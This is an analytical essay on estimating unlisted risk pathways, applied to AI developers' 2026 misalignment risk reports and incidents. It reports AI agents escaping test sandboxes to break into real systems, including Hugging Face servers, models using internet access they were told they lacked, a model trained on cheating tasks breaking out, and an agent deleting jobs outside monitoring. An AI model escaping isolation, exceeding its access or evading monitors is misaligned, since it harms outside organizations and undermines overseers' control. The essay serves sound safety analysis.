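When the two teams have similar backgrounds, the result is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is weak evidence that the search is complete. The method also counts pathways without considering how much harm each one causes. Two missing pathways may both be trivial, or one may be the outdated database that harms more patients than all the others combined.

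### Putting a number on unlisted pathways

None of these checks can show that nothing is missing, so the assessment still needs an entry for unlisted pathways, like Kaplan and Garrick's extra category. One way to fill it in is to estimate what share of the total risk they account for. If the listed pathways cause L harmful errors a year and unlisted ones account for a share r of the total, then:

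Total = L ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose the operators of the prescription system have listed the model's missed errors and the outdated database, which together cause 1,200 harmful errors. If they assign 30% of the total to unlisted pathways, they estimate a total of about 1,714, close to the 1,700 they would have calculated had they known about the late kidney tests. If they assign 5%, they estimate only about 1,263.

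Choosing the share is the difficult part. In some fields, past experience provides a starting point. Slovic and colleagues note that about one dam in 300 fails when engineers first fill its reservoir. The engineers of a new dam may have good reasons to think theirs is safer, but they should at least explain how it differs from earlier dams. No comparable figure exists for a new type of AI model.

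The fault-tree experiment suggests a way to make a better guess at the residual. Students attributed 39 failures in 100 to three branches when those branches were named, but moved only six to "other" when they were not. Instead of asking for a single residual figure, an assessor could first ask what might go wrong with suppliers, with staff workload, with changes after approval, and with uses nobody intended. Some of the answers will be specific enough to list as pathways, and the rest will remind people how much "other" includes.

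The operators can also choose the share to get the result they want. Suppose they may release the system only if it makes 1,500 or fewer harmful errors a year. A share of 20% gives exactly 1,500, so they may release it, but a share of 21% gives 1,519, so they may not. No evidence could distinguish a share of 20% from one of 21%. The operators should therefore choose the share before they calculate the listed risk, and check whether the decision would change if the share were twice as large.

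A residual estimate can justify safeguards that do not depend on knowing what the unlisted pathways are, even though it does not identify them. For example, a hospital that can quickly return to handwritten prescriptions has some protection against faults nobody predicted.

### The residual term in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an explicit term for unlisted pathways, which is unusual in this field. Anthropic divides the catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned behavior by Mythos 5 and Model 2, before mitigation, into three parts. In words:

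Expected harm = harm through the eight listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

The listed and unlisted parts cover misalignment that arises without anyone intending it. In the engineered part, a person or an AI system has deliberately misaligned the model. Anthropic considers this part small because such a change would be hard to hide from its checks and few people would have a motive to try.

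Anthropic examines the listed part in detail. It separates misalignment it has observed from misalignment it might have missed, and behavior that appears across many situations from behavior that appears only in some. It then gives arguments for how likely each kind is and how likely Anthropic would be to stop it before it caused harm.

For each of the eight pathways, Anthropic argues that the harm is unlikely or that the company would detect or mitigate it in time. Its argument about unlisted pathways is much shorter. Anthropic believes that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could play out and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it can think of. A critic who worked through the report finds this unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic did its best and these were the pathways it came up with.

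The criticism is fair because strong evidence about eight pathways reveals little about a ninth, and difficulty thinking of missing items is what misled the students and mechanics. For the earlier Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed that low risk across the eight pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall, and rated both the reasoning and the information behind this claim as sufficient.

A better case for a small residual would depend on evidence that applies to every pathway. Anthropic had some in the earlier report, arguing that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from its tests. If both claims are true, deliberate sabotage is unlikely, even by a method nobody has listed. But METR was unsure that the model couldn't hide its goals, and it found significant problems with the reasoning. In August, Anthropic relied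 heavily on a similar claim, that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence.

If that claim is wrong, the estimates for the listed and unlisted parts could both be too low, so Anthropic cannot treat a low estimate for one as independent support for the other.

Anthropic could test the list more directly by asking two outside teams to write their own lists of misalignment pathways before seeing Anthropic's eight. If neither team found anything new, that would be only modest evidence that the list is good, since AI safety specialists tend to have read the same papers. If either team found a serious ninth pathway, Anthropic would have to assess it and would have reason to raise its estimate for pathways still unlisted.

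## Checking a scenario set against incidents and near misses

An incident can reveal a pathway that the scenario set missed. Afterward, anyone can check whether the set, as it stood before the incident, included that pathway. Banks test their financial risk models in a similar way, which they call back-testing.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's case about its eight misalignment pathways would count for much only if the eight were a held-out test set, meaning examples the developer had not seen while preparing its defenses. Checking scenarios against incidents comes closer to such a test, because the developer did not choose the incidents.

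The analyst should write out the incident's causal chain before looking at the scenario list, because it is easy to read an entry too loosely and count it as a match. For example, a wrong dose caused by a late kidney test would match the heading "incorrect medical advice" but not the model error listed under it.

### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

Reactor cores rarely suffer severe damage, so a regulator that waited for accidents would have few events to test a list against. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses partial failures, called precursors, which could have led to severe core damage "if additional failures had occurred". It created its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979 in response to the Lewis group's report on the Reactor Safety Study. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) places the program's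 creation shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

NRC staff read reports from plant operators and inspectors and calculate how close each event came to core damage. If an event such as a loss of outside power occurred, they calculate the probability that it would go on to damage the core. If a part was broken or weakened for a time, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. The NRC counts a degraded condition as a precursor if the increase is at least 1 in a million, and it calls any event with a probability or increase of at least 1 in 1,000 a significant precursor.

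The NRC's events for 2024 include an oil leak from an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, caused by a failed gasket. The entry gives a duration of 195 days. An invented calculation shows how such a fault can get a score. Suppose that a plant has two emergency generators and one is out of action for 195 days. The plant has a 2% chance of losing outside power in that time, the other generator fails 1 time in 100, and operators fail to restore power in time 1 time in 20. If these are independent, the chance of core damage is:

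0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

With both generators available, the first would also have to fail, and if it does so 1 time in 100, the chance is only 1 in 10 million. The broken generator therefore adds about 9.9 in a million to that chance, roughly ten times the threshold, even if the plant never loses power.

Most reported events score far lower. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* lists 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 scored above 1 in a million, 26 above 1 in 1,000, and three, including the Browns Ferry fire, above 1 in 10. In a later review of one decade, the NRC counted 138 precursors and dated the last significant one to 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had several degraded conditions at once.

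One of the program's aims is a "partial validation" of the NRC's standards for risk assessment. The validation is only partial because each score comes from a model of the plant. If the model omits a way that a broken generator could lead to core damage, the generator's score will be too low. Analysts of AI systems seldom have the failure rates needed to calculate such a score, but they can still ask which protections remained after a near miss and how often each of those fails.

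### What AI incident records contain

Several groups collect public reports of harm from AI. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used the AI Incident Database, which had indexed more than 1,200 incidents and near misses since November 2020. Hoffmann works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers had already examined more than 200 of the incidents in detail. From these Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm, then checked them by classifying a random sample of 200 incidents:

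- **Harm by design:** somebody builds the system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
- **Misuse:** a user turns a system to harmful ends that its developer did not intend.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** a cyberattack makes the system behave harmfully or fail to act.
- **AI failures:** the system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased.
- **Failures of human oversight:** the people and the system fail as a team.
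- **Integration harm:** deploying the system in a particular setting does harm that nobody intended.

An assessor can use the six mechanisms to check quickly whether a scenario set is missing whole types of pathway. Hoffmann suggests them as a starting point for companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice. They describe only what is in the database, so there may be others. Several can operate in the same incident.

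Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, because many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. This is a reason not to rely on capability thresholds to find today's harms, but it provides little evidence about harms that only a much more capable model could cause.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They combined the AI Incident Database with a second repository and removed incidents involving other kinds of AI by hand. Two researchers classified a tenth of the incidents together, then worked separately and settled their disagreements. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and all the failures that contributed most directly.

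Most of the incidents involved failures in how people used the system, and malicious use was common. Most also harmed people who had not used the system, so a scenario set limited to what a chatbot might do to its user would miss many of these harms. An earlier study of 639 incidents with AI of all kinds had instead found that most victims were users. The severity of the newer cases is less certain, because Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome when a report left unclear what had happened. For example, they treated a chatbot's advice to put down a dog as wrong, although nobody knew whether it was.

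The third study, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares incidents with lists that people had written. They collected about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards, fewer than 6 in every 1,000 collected.

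The study used a language model to extract 2,863 distinct risks from these cards and compared them with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 recorded incidents. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, safety and the model's limitations, which account for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers emphasized governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which account for less than 15%. Both groups paid too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. The developers range from large companies to individuals, so the result does not show that the most advanced laboratories also neglect these risks, and several of those laboratories list misuse first.

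The three studies partly confirm one another but are not independent, since all use the AI Incident Database. The database depends on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents harms that attract attention. Suppose that in one year AI systems wrongly refuse 10,000 people credit and help criminals carry out 100 frauds. If the press reports 1 refusal in 1,000 and half of the frauds, the database will contain 10 refusals and 50 frauds. Frauds will appear five times as common as refusals, even though there were 100 times as many refusals.

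Hoffmann, like Li and colleagues, also notes that harms without a single triggering event rarely appear in these databases. Hoffmann's examples include students who rely too much on AI and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. The databases are therefore a poor source of probabilities. They are more useful for finding gaps in a scenario set, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a pathway exists.

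### Evaluations that reached real organizations

Three disclosures from the summer of 2026 can be used to back-test developers' own lists. The first concerns tests of hacking ability, in which models attack practice targets with their usual cyber safeguards switched off. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The earliest was in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a US congressional letter to Anthropic (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

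Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of that environment. The incident also depended on the models using that access. They had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic suspects they explained away signs that their targets were real. The company also calls them reckless in pursuit of a narrow task.

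If this inference from Anthropic's description is right, the minimal cut set has two members: an open connection and a model that would use it harmfully. But Anthropic had described both behaviors in earlier documents about its models. If the second condition was often present, the wrong setting was close to a single point of failure.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave models internet access, supports this reading. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that ten of those runs led to actions against real targets.

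Anthropic's February list did not include this pathway, judging by its headings. None of the eight sabotage pathways was a break-in at an outside organization during a badly configured test, and cyberattacks were not a separate threat model. Anthropic could fairly reply that the list covers only catastrophes, but the company later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment because of incidents in cyber evaluations, so it evidently considers such incidents relevant to the list.

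### The attack on Hugging Face

More protections were missing or failed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents escaped an isolated test environment through previously unknown flaws in supporting software. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses on its public products and without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

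People also missed warnings. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. The harm did need several conditions, but at least the first two were ordinary features of the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and the models rarely gave up. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

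OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test in June.

The agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, took four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company and an account at a third service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

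OpenAI's framework included the broad categories for this incident, since it tracked cyberattacks and treated some forms of AI autonomy as research topics. Its isolation controls were also meant to prevent unauthorized network activity, so OpenAI had anticipated the first step. The later steps are harder to find in the framework, particularly separate test runs pooling their discoveries to attack another company. OpenAI now tells organizations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, which suggests, but does not prove, that it had made this assumption in its own earlier threat model.

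The account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13.

### A gap in the biological classifiers

The clearest test of a published list is a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that involved no escape. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on traffic from contractors who rate and converse with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this traffic included about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

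One setting had disabled both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Because of this common cause, the record could not reveal that the blocking was off. The setting appears to have been a single point of failure for the safeguard but not for a biological attack, which would also have required a malicious contractor, useful help from the model and success in the remaining steps.

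Anthropic later had another of its models search all the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

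This is reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have been hired for those exercises. If 19 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five.

Anthropic's February report covered people with few resources who want biological weapons, but it omitted one route to that threat. Anthropic now admits that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Because of this omission, the February estimate relied on a safeguard that was absent for a large group of users. Anthropic has since revised its February assessment from very low risk to low.

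### What incidents cannot reveal

Incidents can make a scenario set look worse than it is, because listed pathways are more likely to have safeguards. Suppose 100 accidents would happen in a year without safeguards, and a developer's list covers 90 of them. If the developer's safeguards prevent 90% of the listed accidents and none of the others, 9 listed and 10 unlisted accidents still occur. More than half of the incidents then come from outside the list, even though it covered 90% of the potential accidents. Three striking failures in one summer are therefore good evidence of particular gaps, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of all pathways developers have missed.

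The opposite error is to keep only pathways that have already led to incidents. An assessor who listed pathways from incident databases alone would leave out a pathway to a pandemic, because it will have no incidents until it is too late to learn from them.

Near misses are harder to interpret than accidents because the remaining protections may have prevented harm, or nothing may have tested them. If one person in a million would use a contractor's job to seek help with a weapon, there would be about a 95% chance that a group of 50,000 contractors included no such person. A review would then probably find no harm even if the remaining protections were ineffective.

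One protection that worked in the Hugging Face intrusion was the company's own detection. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with it. An assessor should not credit OpenAI's controls with limiting harm that Hugging Face detected.

Some near misses leave no trace. The blog post on Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs while working outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. The post also gives a sampling rate of 0.2% for one category of internal traffic. At that rate, a fault that affected 100 exchanges would have an 18% chance of appearing in the sample.

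### What the developers changed

In August Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic misalignment from very low to low. It thought its detailed arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but wanted to allow for more uncertainty. After the classifier gap, it also concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were more likely. An estimate for unlisted pathways should rise after a discovery like this, though nobody can say exactly how much.

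Both companies changed their evaluations too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, state what the model may do, and stop any run that goes beyond those limits. OpenAI requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff should stop a run if they are still unsure about the alert, whereas in June the run continued.

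OpenAI also wants controls that prevent any single compromised task or service from providing access to the internet, a requirement similar to the single failure criterion for nuclear reactors. It has also built a test that measures how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during an evaluation. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. Without such a test, an assessor would have had to guess how much those protections reduce the attacks.

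To examine a possible cause of the incidents, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The result is a good reason to list flawed training tasks as a hazard, but it does not establish that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic offers them only as a partial explanation.

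Anthropic's August Risk Report hardly changed the company's published list of misalignment pathways. But the report formally covered only the period up to July 15, before Anthropic had found the three break-ins, so the next Risk Report will be a fairer test of whether the company adds new pathways as well as new safeguards.
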